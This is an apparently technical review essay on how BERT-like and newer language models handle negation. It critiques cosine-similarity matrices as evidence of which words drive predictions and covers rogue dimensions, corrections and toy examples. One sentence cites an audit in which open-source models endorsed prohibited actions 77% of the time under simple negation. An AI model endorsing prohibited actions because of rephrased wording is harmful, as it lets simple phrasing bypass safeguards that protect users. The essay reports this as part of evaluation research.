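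Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit for *mother* is 5 higher than the logit for *lawyer* in "A mom is a [MASK]", but only 1 higher in "A mom is not a [MASK]". The odds in favour of *mother* over *lawyer* fall from about 148 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. *Mother* still ranks above *lawyer*, so a count of top words would not change.

This happens on a large scale in newer models that predict the next word of a text instead of filling gaps. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six of them on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each pair, let $a$ be the right answer to the plain prompt and $b$ the right answer to the negated one. A model counts as sensitive to the negation in that pair if

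$$\ell_{\text{neg}}(b) - \ell_{\text{neg}}(a) > \ell_{\text{plain}}(b) - \ell_{\text{plain}}(a)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit in the negated or plain prompt. The models preferred the right answer in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the plain ones. But the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. Zhou and colleagues trace many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. When they blocked most of this attention, the accuracy of one model, Mistral, on negated prompts rose from 45% to 66%. These models process the negation, and something else outweighs it.

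For BERT itself, there is better evidence that *not* has little effect. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) put all the necessary information into the text, so the answer does not depend on facts about the world. One example is "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]." For each model, they kept only examples where the model's top prediction repeated the verb, here *smoke*. They then changed the second sentence to "She isn't happy to [MASK]", which rules the verb out. As a control, they added *very* instead, which should not change the prediction.

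Base-size BERT dropped the verb in 3.6% of cases after the negation, in 1.2% when the first sentence was negated instead, and in 25.5% after *very*. Large RoBERTa dropped it in 64.7% and 82.8% of cases after the two negations, and in 26% after *very*. Base-size RoBERTa, the version in the 2022 study, dropped the verb more than twice as often after a negated first sentence as after *very*, but did poorly in a follow-up test that repeated the person's name instead of using a pronoun.

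The claim that models ignore negation is therefore much closer to the truth for BERT than for RoBERTa, at least in sentences like these. BERT's results here differ from the 2022 counts, in which its top word changed in 54% of the negation pairs. Kletz and colleagues used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and chose sentences that strongly favour one verb, which may explain part of the difference. Many of the 2022 pairs also change more than the negation, such as *has* to *does not have*, and this may have contributed.

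Gubelmann and Handschuh had earlier used short contexts of this kind and found that nearly all the models they tested were sensitive to negation. Kletz and colleagues showed that some of this effect came from other differences between the positive and negative texts, including words such as *really*.

Negation still caused errors in language models in 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the plain question correctly, they repeated that answer, here *Madrid*, in 37% to 71% of cases. Of the two commercial models in the study, neither of them its maker's strongest, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated it.

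*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word *not*. It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

Yoon and colleagues also traced how the negation reaches the answer in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They replaced the information passing between particular words with the information from the matching question without the negation, and measured how much the answer's score changed. The direct route from *not* to the position where the answer forms had little effect. Most of the influence reached the answer through words such as "the capital of". If BERT works similarly, *not* could affect a prediction by changing the vector at *mom*, and a reader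 of the matrix would attribute the effect to *mom*.

### What the pictures seemed to show

Kalouli and colleagues used the matrices to find out what goes wrong inside the models. Their main example is the insect pair in BERT, where the quantifier's cells are white for body parts and coloured for *nothing*, *died* and *eaten*. They report that, in general, the predicted word's similarity to the function word is low when the predicted word is related in meaning to the subject and higher when it is not. They take this to mean that the related words distract the model from the function word.

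The example is less clear than it looks. Insects have legs and heads, so a body part is a correct answer after *all* and a mistake only after *no*. The white cell for *all* therefore accompanies a good prediction. The words in the coloured rows also differ from body parts in ways unrelated to insects. *Nothing* expresses a quantity, as *all* does, so the two might have similar vectors for that reason alone. *Died* and *eaten* turn *have* into an auxiliary verb, and "All insects have died" is a good sentence in which *all* has its usual meaning.

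**Place names.** For sentences such as "Peter was born in Memphis or in [MASK]", BERT's predictions were always names, and the matrices show high similarity between the predicted name and the one in the sentence. Kalouli and colleagues infer that the place name drives the prediction and the rest of the sentence has no effect. They add that BERT ranks some states first more often than others when the sentence rules them out (Texas and Florida more than Indiana and Minnesota, for example), perhaps because the training text mentions those states together with their cities more often.

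The difference between states fits a co-occurrence explanation, although the paper gives no frequencies. The similarity adds little evidence, since two place names would probably have similar vectors however the model came to predict one of them. The prediction of a place also doesn't show that the rest of the sentence had no effect. Both grammar and meaning call for a place after "born in Memphis or in", and the model may have used *born*, *or* and *in* to predict one.

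Kalouli and colleagues conclude that the verb affects the predictions more than the subject does. ALBERT gives the same predictions for "A fly flies without [MASK]" and "A bird flies without [MASK]", and for other animals that fly. RoBERTa behaves similarly with "A cat walks without [MASK]" and "A bear walks without [MASK]", associating *walk* with *shoes*.

This conclusion has better support than the other two, and that support comes from a small experiment on the model's input rather than from the colours of the matrices. Kalouli and colleagues changed the subject, kept the verb and found that the predictions stayed the same. They did not report how often this happened across the dataset. The conclusion may also help explain why RoBERTa has so few forbidden words after *without*, since "A cat walks without shoes" is true.

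Kalouli and colleagues report that when a predicted word is about equally similar to all the words in the sentence, the prediction is usually neither inconsistent nor forbidden. They take this as a sign that the model used the whole context, and they say the pattern holds whether the similarities are all high or all low. When they are all low, the function word has a low similarity to the predicted word, yet the prediction is usually fine. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a pale cell (low similarity) at *not* means the model ignored *not*.

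The paper includes no counts for any of these colour patterns, and its appendix contains only sample sentences from each dataset. The researchers do not state in the main text how many matrices they examined, how they chose the ones they printed, or how pale a cell had to be to count as low. Words such as "mostly" and "in many cases" therefore rest on their impressions from browsing the interface. They had the data to compare the average similarity of *not* to forbidden predictions with its average similarity to allowed ones. A clear difference would have shown that the pattern is real, though not what causes it.

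### From pale cells to ignored words

Kalouli and colleagues do not spell out how they get from a pale cell to an ignored word, apart from noting that attention weights seem to agree. Their inference needs three premises:

1. High cosine similarity between two vectors means that they share content, and low similarity means that they share little. This is how a white cell at *all* becomes a statement that the vector for a body part has little in common with the quantifier.

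2. If the predicted word shares content with a context word, that context word contributed to the prediction, and if it does not, the model ignored the context word. Kalouli and colleagues rely on this in their reading of evenly coloured rows. They support it with earlier findings about words already in a sentence, where function words become similar to the rest in the higher layers.

3. What holds at the chosen layer holds for the computation behind the output. The matrices come from layer 11, and the conclusion is about everything the model did to arrive at its prediction, including any effect that *not* had on the gap or on other words in the ten layers before.

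## What cosine similarity measures in a transformer's vectors

A white cell at *all* is evidence about the quantifier only if low cosine similarity means that two vectors share little content. This assumption holds reasonably well for older word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) note in *All Bark and No Bite* that cosine similarities in these models agree well with people's ratings of word similarity. In a transformer's contextual vectors, however, a handful of the 768 coordinates can determine most of the cosine similarity.

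### How similar are two random words?

Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three models, including BERT and GPT-2, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be about zero. It was well above zero in almost every layer, and close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. The average is now a common measure of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

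A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing the average similarity between random words. As Ethayarajh points out, a score of 0.95 is high if random words average zero, but low if they average 0.99. In the 2019 study, Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting each layer's random average from that layer's scores.

Subtracting the average similarity between random words can reverse a finding. Sevastjanova and El-Assady report that the words of a sentence become more similar to each other in BERT's upper layers. Ethayarajh subtracted this average and found that they become less similar, though still more similar than random words.

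Kalouli and colleagues (2022) cite Ethayarajh (2019) in support of the claim that function words become similar to the rest of their sentence in the higher layers. But Ethayarajh found that the vectors of words like *the* and *of* vary unusually widely from one sentence to another, which does not imply that they come to resemble the other words in the sentence.

### Splitting a similarity into coordinates

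A cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so it is possible to calculate how much each coordinate contributes:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

An example uses three invented vectors, $u = (10, 1, 0)$, $v = (10, 0, 1)$ and $w = (2, 1, 0)$. The dot product of $u$ and $v$ is 100 and both have length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.990. The cosine similarity of $u$ and $w$ is $21/(\sqrt{101}\sqrt{5})$, or 0.934. By this measure, $v$ is more similar to $u$ than $w$ is.

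Deleting the first coordinate reverses the order. Both $u$ and $w$ become (1, 0), with a similarity of 1, while $v$ becomes (0, 1), with a similarity of 0 to $u$. The first coordinate had supplied all of the 0.990 similarity between $u$ and $v$, and 0.890 of the 0.934 between $u$ and $w$. Although $w$ matches $u$ exactly in the other coordinates, $v$ scored higher because it has the same large first coordinate as $u$.

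Timkey and van Schijndel found that some coordinates contribute far more than others to cosine similarity in real models, and called them rogue dimensions. They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet in sequences of 128 tokens. They then drew 500,000 random pairs of the resulting token vectors, split each pair's cosine similarity into its 768 terms, one per coordinate, and averaged each term over all the pairs. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate supplied 88% of the average similarity, compared with the roughly 0.13% it would supply if all coordinates contributed equally.

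A large contribution to the average is not necessarily harmful. If a coordinate had nearly the same large value for every token, it would push all the similarities up, but the differences between pairs would still come from the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also computed the similarities without the largest coordinate and correlated them with the original ones. The square of this correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates explain. The results for layer 11 were:

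| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of random pairs | 0.506 | 0.696 |
| Share from the largest coordinate | 88% | 67% |
| Share from the three largest | 89% | 95% |
| $r^2$ without the largest coordinate | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| $r^2$ without the three largest | 0.048 | 0.319 |

In BERT, cosine similarity computed on the other 767 coordinates explains less than 5% of the variance in cosine similarity between the full vectors, so it is a poor predictor of which pairs of tokens have a high cosine similarity in the full vectors. RoBERTa is less extreme, but the coordinates other than its three largest explain only about a third of the variance.

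Of BERT's layers, layer 11 has the highest average cosine similarity and the lowest $r^2$. The average similarity is 0.066 and the $r^2$ is 0.999 for the static embeddings, compared with 0.382 and 0.343 at layer 6, and 0.370 and 0.213 at layer 12. Kalouli and colleagues chose layer 11, where, by this test, cosine similarity reflects the vectors as a whole least well.

### What this means for the 2022 matrices

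The two studies used closely matching models. Both took them from Hugging Face, and Timkey and van Schijndel's vectors have the same length as those of the base-size models in the 2022 study. Timkey and van Schijndel do not specify whether their BERT distinguishes capital letters, so their BERT figures may come from a different version than the one Kalouli and colleagues tested. The layer numbers agree, since Timkey and van Schijndel count the static embeddings as layer 0, making their layer 11 the second to last of twelve, as in the 2022 study.

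RoBERTa's higher average is a likely reason its matrices are darker than BERT's. In RoBERTa, the three largest coordinates contribute 95% of the 0.696 average, or about 0.66, and the others contribute about 0.04. In BERT, the three largest contribute about 0.45 and the others about 0.06. The whole difference between the averages therefore comes from three coordinates in each model. RoBERTa would tend to produce dark matrices even for unrelated words, so its dark matrices don't show that it used the whole context.

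These averages are for random pairs, while a matrix compares words in one sentence. The difference between the models seems to hold there too. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, used multilingual versions of both models to compare all pairs of tokens within each of 1,000 English sentences. The similarities were generally higher and closer together in RoBERTa than in BERT. Neither study tested ALBERT, so the cause of its dark matrices is still unknown.

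The $r^2$ of 0.046 may be too low for words in a short sentence. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions take unusual values at full stops, at the first position of the input, or at both, so some of the variation among random pairs must come from whether a pair includes such a token. "A mom is not a [MASK]" has no full stop, and its matrix has no column for the start marker. If the rogue coordinate is nearly the same at *mom*, *is* and *not*, it darkens their cells about equally, and the differences between cells come from the other coordinates. Computing $r^2$ for pairs within the test sentences would settle this.

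Vectors for random tokens at layer 11 of BERT have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, which adds to the doubts about the white cells in the insect example. Either the colour scale starts well above zero, or at least one of the vectors did not come from layer 11.

### Do the dominant coordinates affect predictions?

If a model relied mainly on its rogue dimensions to choose words, a measure that consisted mostly of those dimensions would be appropriate. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and comparing the model's probabilities before and after. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

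$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

where $P(w)$ is the original probability of the vocabulary word $w$ and $P'(w)$ is its probability after the change. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. They averaged it over 10,000 predictions for each coordinate in the last four layers.

The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions to the same degree in any of the four models. The mismatch was clearest in the last layer of XLNet, where a single coordinate supplied 97% of the average similarity and had almost no effect on the output. It was milder in BERT's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel add that removing a rogue dimension often changes the predictions more than removing an ordinary one. Rogue dimensions can therefore affect the output, but their share of the cosine similarity is a poor measure of how much.

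Two later studies found that such coordinates, also called outlier dimensions, have a function in the model. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training text. Removing some of them harms masked word prediction most in the middle layers, while the effect of removing others grows towards the last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines the last layers of many newer language models and finds that outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent words. The other dimensions can together outweigh this effect when a rarer word is needed.

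If BERT's dominant coordinate works similarly, a dark cell might partly reflect a general preference for common words. That preference would contribute to the prediction, but it wouldn't be specific to *not* or *mom*.

Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. The 2022 study of outlier dimensions attributes it to the very uneven frequencies of words in text rather than to the transformer design. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) attributes it to the design, because anisotropy also appears in models that read characters, in models for other kinds of data, and even in untrained layers. It reports that queries and keys drift in a shared direction during training, which makes it easier for a head to concentrate its attention on a few tokens. Both explanations could be partly right. Under either explanation, some of the similarity between two vectors has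 little to do with what the words mean.

### Same predictions, different similarities

Similarity and prediction can also mismatch in theory. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that a simple linear model can make the same predictions with many different cosine similarities between its embeddings.

Their model recommends items to users. A matrix $X$ records which users chose which items, and training finds two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that reconstruct $X$ as $XAB^\top$. Each row of $XA$ is a user's vector, and each row of $B$ is an item's vector. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on large values:

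$$\lVert X - XAB^\top\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert AB^\top\rVert^2$$

Now choose any diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal, and replace $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$. This multiplies each coordinate of the user vectors by some number and divides the same coordinate of the item vectors by it. The product does not change:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A D D^{-1} B^\top = AB^\top$$

Both the error and the penalty depend only on this product, so the new matrices are exactly as good as the old ones and give the same predictions. But the cosine similarity between the vectors of two items, $b_i$ and $b_j$, becomes

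$$\frac{b_i D^{-2} b_j^\top}{\lVert b_i D^{-1}\rVert\,\lVert b_j D^{-1}\rVert}$$

which depends on $D$.

If two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has the vector (2, 1), the user's scores for the items are 3 and 1, and the items' cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of both item vectors by 3 and dividing the user's first coordinate by 3 gives the item vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user vector (2/3, 1). The scores don't change, but the items' similarity rises to 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate instead makes it −0.8. Because the model behaves the same way in all three cases, its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one of these similarities over the others.

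The proof depends on the penalty. If training penalises the user and item vectors separately, as $\lambda(\lVert XA\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2)$, rescaling changes the total penalty, and the best solution is unique except for rotations, which do not change cosine similarities. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique similarities are the best measure of meaning.

They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, because training may regularise each layer differently, but they do not prove this. How far the argument applies to BERT depends on which vectors one compares.

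The argument carries over exactly to layer 12. The last step of that layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, and the prediction head then multiplies the result by the matrix $W$. Tripling the scale and shift of one coordinate and dividing the matching column of $W$ by 3 would leave the logits the same for every sentence but change the cosine similarities between layer-12 vectors. A coordinate can therefore be huge and still have little effect, because the next matrix can give it tiny weights.

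The exact argument does not hold for layer 11, the layer in the 2022 study. Layer 12 multiplies these vectors by learned matrices, which could undo a rescaling. But its residual connection also adds the vectors directly to the attention output before normalising the sum, and no weight on that path could undo the change. Rescaling a single coordinate would therefore generally alter the predictions.

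The logit is a dot product of a word's output vector and $g(h)$, just as the score for a user and an item is a dot product of their vectors. In a model with separate input and output vectors, one could rescale the output vectors freely. BERT uses the same static embeddings for both, so rescaling them would also change its input.

The result is therefore a reason for caution about layer 11, but it does not prove that the layer's similarities are arbitrary. A trained model has one fixed set of weights, and its cosine similarities are facts about those weights. It is harder to treat them as facts about how the model predicts, because another model could make the same predictions with different similarities.

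### Frequent words

Cosine similarity behaves differently for common words, and function words are among the most common in English. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's similarities with human judgements on about 5,400 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair shared a noun or verb, and experts had labelled whether it had the same meaning in both. Zhou and colleagues averaged the word's vectors in each sentence over the last four layers, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. They predicted that the meanings were the same if the similarity was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data.

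For the most frequent tenth of the examples, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% counted as the same by cosine similarity. The effect remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of meanings each word has. It also appeared in a second dataset that includes pairs of different words, where pairs with more frequent words tended to have lower cosine similarities than other pairs that people rated as equally similar.

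This may be because the vectors of frequent words are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball that contained all ten vectors. The ball's radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency (correlation 0.62). If a word's vectors cover a wider region, fewer of them lie at a small angle to any given vector.

This puts *not*, *all* and *or* at a disadvantage against words like *insects*. Their cells may be paler simply because the words are common, regardless of how much the model uses them. The evidence is indirect, since the main dataset has only nouns and verbs, but it fits Ethayarajh's finding that the vectors of function words vary unusually widely.

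However, frequency cannot fully explain the insect example, where the cell for *all* is darker beside *nothing* than beside words for body parts. The frequency of *all* is the same in every row, so only the frequencies of the predicted words could matter. Common predicted words should lower the similarity, so if *nothing* is more frequent than the words for body parts, the cell beside it should be paler.

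A simple correction for frequency does not help much. In Zhou and colleagues' study, cosine similarity alone explained 44.3% of the variance in human ratings, and adding frequency raised this only to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes a later method that adjusts vector lengths by word frequency and reports that it removes the underestimation.

### Correcting the similarities

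Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs, as Ethayarajh did, makes models easier to compare. A cell of 0.80 is about 0.29 above that average in layer 11 of BERT, but only about 0.10 above it in RoBERTa. Within one model and layer, though, this subtracts the same number from every cell, so it cannot change which cells are darker. Correcting for rogue dimensions requires changing the vectors or the measure.

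Timkey and van Schijndel tested three main ways to do this. The simplest is standardisation, which uses the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each coordinate over a corpus:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After this step, every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so none can dominate merely because its numbers are large. Treating the three vectors from the earlier example as the whole corpus gives $u$ a cosine similarity of 0 to $w$ and −0.58 to $v$, so $w$ is now closer to $u$ than $v$ is. The similarity of $u$ and $w$ was 1 when the first coordinate was deleted, and it is lower here because standardisation shrinks that coordinate's influence without discarding it.

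Another correction subtracts the average vector and then removes the directions in which the vectors vary most, known as the top principal components. A rogue dimension usually lies close to one of these directions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven of the 768 principal components.

The remaining method replaces each vector's numbers with their ranks and correlates the ranks. In the example, $u$ and $w$ both have the ranks (3, 2, 1), so their rank correlation is 1. The ranks of $v$ are (3, 1, 2), so its rank correlation with $u$ is 0.5. The largest number counts only as the highest rank, no matter how large it is. This method needs no corpus, so it would be the easiest to apply to an existing matrix.

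Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the corrections make similarities more meaningful by comparing them with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardisation worked best and improved agreement with the ratings in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. Removing the top components usually helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Rank correlation helped in all layers, though often less than the other two corrections. They plot these gains as curves rather than giving numbers.

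After the corrections, similarities from the later layers agreed with human ratings as well as those from the middle layers, or better. The later layers still contained information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the uncorrected similarities. Earlier research had found poor agreement with human ratings in the last layers and suggested that they lose this information.

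People in these tests rated words without seeing them in a sentence, so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences before comparing them. A similarity matrix uses each word's vector from a single sentence. Better agreement for averaged vectors makes it more likely, but not certain, that correcting a matrix makes the similarity between *all* and *legs* in one sentence more meaningful.

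Kalouli and colleagues do not mention any of these corrections. In the pattern they describe, function words are paler than predictions related to the subject, and this difference might not remain after standardisation. Checking would require only the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate at layer 11 and a second run of the same comparison. Standardisation would also make a cosine similarity of zero easier to interpret, because it would be close to the average for random pairs of tokens.

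### Which models need correction?

Newer work shows that the size of the problem varies widely between models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models, using seven datasets with human labels. For ten models, no measure beat cosine similarity by a useful margin. Developers had trained most of these ten specifically to give similar sentences similar vectors. In the other nine, including BERT and RoBERTa, a few directions held much of the variance, and rank correlation agreed with the labels better than cosine similarity did, by an average of 0.053.

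The best predictor of the gain was the share of variance in the most variable coordinate. This share was 1.5% in BERT and 8.4% in RoBERTa, compared with 41% in GPT-2 and at most 0.5% in the ten models where cosine similarity worked well.

Parupudi also removed the ten strongest directions from each model's vectors. In the nine affected models, the average correlation between cosine similarity and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine similarity shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%, so the improvement did not come merely from having fewer dimensions. In the ten other models, removing the strongest directions slightly lowered the correlation because those directions contained useful information.

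A single anisotropy score would not be enough to choose a correction. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) explains why for IsoScore\*, which depends only on how much the vectors vary along their principal directions. The score measures how uneven the variation is, but does not identify which directions are responsible.

Cosine similarities can still be informative when anisotropy is high. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested RoBERTa without further training, averaging its token vectors to get one vector per sentence. The cosine similarities of 1,500 sentence pairs averaged 0.984, yet their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.650. The values were squeezed into a narrow range but still put the pairs in a sensible order. A colour scale from 0 to 1 would hide that order, because nearly all the values would look black.

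Corrections can also show what two vectors have in common. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, first give all directions equal variance, then rotate the vectors so that their coordinates are as independent as possible. Many of the new coordinates have a theme that is recognisable from the words with the highest values. In GloVe, for example, *ultraviolet* and *light* have a similarity of 0.485 after this transformation, and 0.296 of it comes from one coordinate whose top words relate to the spectrum.

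Yamagiwa and colleagues found over 100 such coordinates with matching themes in GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa and two other models. The method might show whether *all* resembles *nothing* in the insect example because both express quantities. This would be a more modest explanation than the one in the 2022 study.

The predicted word's vector in the 2022 matrices may have been a static embedding. Similar static embeddings need not be a sign of related meanings, even after subtracting the average vector. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, made this correction and looked up the nearest neighbours of words in the input embeddings of six recent language models. Most were the same word written differently. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of *run* were all versions of *run* with a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark, and did not include *running* or *ran*. The BERT in the 2022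 study ignores capital letters, so it cannot show quite this pattern.

### Low similarity with shared information

The corrections remove similarity that has nothing to do with content, which addresses the part of the premise that high similarity means shared content. The 2022 argument depends more on the part that low similarity means little shared content, and Nastase and Merlo found direct evidence against this.

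In one study, researchers represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, by the vector of the marker that BERT-like models put at the start, or by the vector of one random token. In two of the four models they studied, Electra and DeBERTa, the start marker's vector was almost at right angles to the average vector. Their cosine similarity therefore suggested that the two had almost nothing in common, yet simple classifiers trained on either one did about equally well on a large set of tests of grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were very similar, but the classifiers' scores differed widely on some tasks.

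Nastase and Merlo tested whether different kinds of vector contained the same information in the same form. They trained a small network to recognise the pattern of phrases in a sentence from one kind of vector, then tested it on the others, using 4,004 sentences with 14 patterns. In Electra, a network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the others, so even vectors at nearly right angles contained this information in a form that the same network could use.

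Two vectors can share information that a network uses and still have low cosine similarity, because the network can give some coordinates large weights and ignore others. For example, the vectors might agree closely on the 50 coordinates that matter for a task and differ on the remaining 718. Their cosine similarity would be low, since it gives no extra weight to those 50. Standardisation does not solve this, because it makes all coordinates count about equally, whether or not the model uses them. The vector of a predicted word could therefore share information about negation with the vector at *not* even though the matrix cell for that pair is white.

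## Whether similarity to a context word shows why a word was predicted

Even if the corrections for rogue dimensions worked perfectly and cosine similarity measured only shared content, the 2022 argument would still depend on two other premises. One is that a context word's similarity to the predicted word shows its influence on the prediction. The other is that layer 11 is representative of the whole computation.

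### A worked example

A model with a single attention step and three-number vectors is small enough to check by hand. Suppose such a model fills the gap in "A mom is not a [MASK]" with either *mother* or *father*, and only *mom* and *not* affect its choice. *Mom* and *mother* both have the vector (1, 0, 0), *father* has (0.8, 0.6, 0), and *not* has (0, 0, 1). Each vector has length 1, so their cosine similarities equal their dot products.

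The attention step gives *mom* and *not* a weight of 0.5 each. The value vector from *mom* is (1, 0, 0) and the one from *not* is (−2, 2, 0), so the vector in the gap is

$$h = 0.5\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.5\,(-2, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$$

Each candidate's score is the dot product of its vector with $h$. *Father* scores 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 and *mother* scores −0.5, so the model predicts *father*. The contribution from *not* changes the prediction from *mother* to *father*, because without it $h$ would be (0.5, 0, 0), and *mother* would score 0.5 and *father* 0.4.

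Since $h$ is a sum, each score splits exactly into a part from *mom* and a part from *not*:

| Candidate | Cosine with *mom* | Cosine with *not* | Score from *mom* | Score from *not* | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| mother | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The word *not* shifts the prediction toward *father* by 0.8, while *mom* shifts it toward *mother* by 0.1. A reader of a similarity matrix would naturally conclude that the model chose *father* because of *mom* and ignored the negation, since the row for *father* would be dark at *mom* and blank at *not*.

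The matrix fails here because it compares the words' own vectors, while the prediction depends on their value vectors. The vector of *not* is at right angles to its value vector. If that value vector were (0, 0, 0), *not* would have no effect and the model would predict *mother*, but the matrix would be the same. A dark cell doesn't show that a context word contributed to the prediction either. If all the attention went to *not*, the model would still predict *father*, by a score of −0.4 to −2, and *mom* would contribute nothing, but the cell for *father* and *mom* would still be 0.8.

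These numbers are the most extreme case of the failure, and they are not evidence about BERT. A trained model computes value vectors from the words' vectors, so the more similar words could still have more influence in most cases. Testing this requires experiments, because the matrix alone does not show influence.

### Ruling out other words

In the example, *not* also lowers the score of *father*, from 0.4 to 0.2. The model predicts *father* only because *not* lowers the score of *mother* much more. A context word can therefore cause the prediction of a word that it does not resemble, and whose score it lowers, by lowering the score of a stronger candidate even more.

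Negation probably works largely by ruling words out. The *not* in "A mom is not a [MASK]" excludes *mother* and *woman* but gives little indication of which other word should follow. *Lawyer* is no more related to negation than *mother* is, so a model that handled *not* correctly could well predict a word whose vector is unlike the vector at *not*. Similarly, the *or* in "Peter was born in Memphis or in [MASK]" should rule out *Tennessee*, but *Chicago* does not resemble *or* any more than *Tennessee* does.

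Kalouli and colleagues instead expect a prediction that uses the whole context to be similar to every word in it. This may be reasonable for a word like *mom*, which suggests related words. But for a word that rules out candidates, a white cell could appear as easily when the model succeeds as when it fails.

Each row of a matrix also covers only one candidate, whereas a prediction is a choice between candidates. Comparing the rows for *father* and *mother* does not explain that choice. In the example, both cells for *not* are zero, although *not* lowers one candidate's score five times as much as the other's.

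### Direction and common causes

A dark cell does not show whether one word affected the other, or which one did. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so *mom* is exactly as similar to *mother* as *mother* is to *mom*. Influence runs only from the sentence to the predicted word, as when changing *mom* to *dad* changes the prediction.

A predicted word can also resemble a context word that had little effect on the prediction. Suppose a model completes "The vet examined the dog and the [MASK]" with *cat*. The cell for *cat* and *dog* would probably be dark, since both words name common pets. The model might have predicted *cat* because of *dog*, or it might have relied mostly on *vet* and given the same answer if the sentence had mentioned a parrot instead of a dog. *Cat* and *dog* would be similar in either case.

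A third word can create some of the similarity between two contextual vectors. If the vectors for *dog* and *cat* both include information from *vet*, they may become more similar even if neither includes information from the other.

### Vectors from another run

Some of the similarity between *father* and *mom* may also come from inserting *father* into the sentence after the model predicted it. The wording of the 2022 paper suggests that the researchers did this and then ran the model again. BERT's attention works in both directions, so the vectors at *mom* and *not* could then include information from *father*. Any similarity this created could not have been a reason for the prediction, because *father* was not in the sentence when the model made it.

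The procedure also produces a complete row of colours for words that the model did not predict. For example, a researcher could insert *volcano* and run the model on "A mom is not a volcano". A simple check would be to compare the rows of the ten predicted words with the rows of similar words that the model ranked low, but Kalouli and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the two sets of rows looked the same, the colours could not explain why the model preferred one set of words to the other.

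Using the predicted word's static embedding would avoid the second run, but that embedding contains no information about how the model arrived at the word in this sentence.

### One layer out of twelve

The layer-11 vectors feed only the last of BERT's twelve attention steps. If the model used *not* in layer 5, the residual connections could carry the effect to the final vector at the gap, even if the layer-11 vector at *not* had low cosine similarity to the predicted word.

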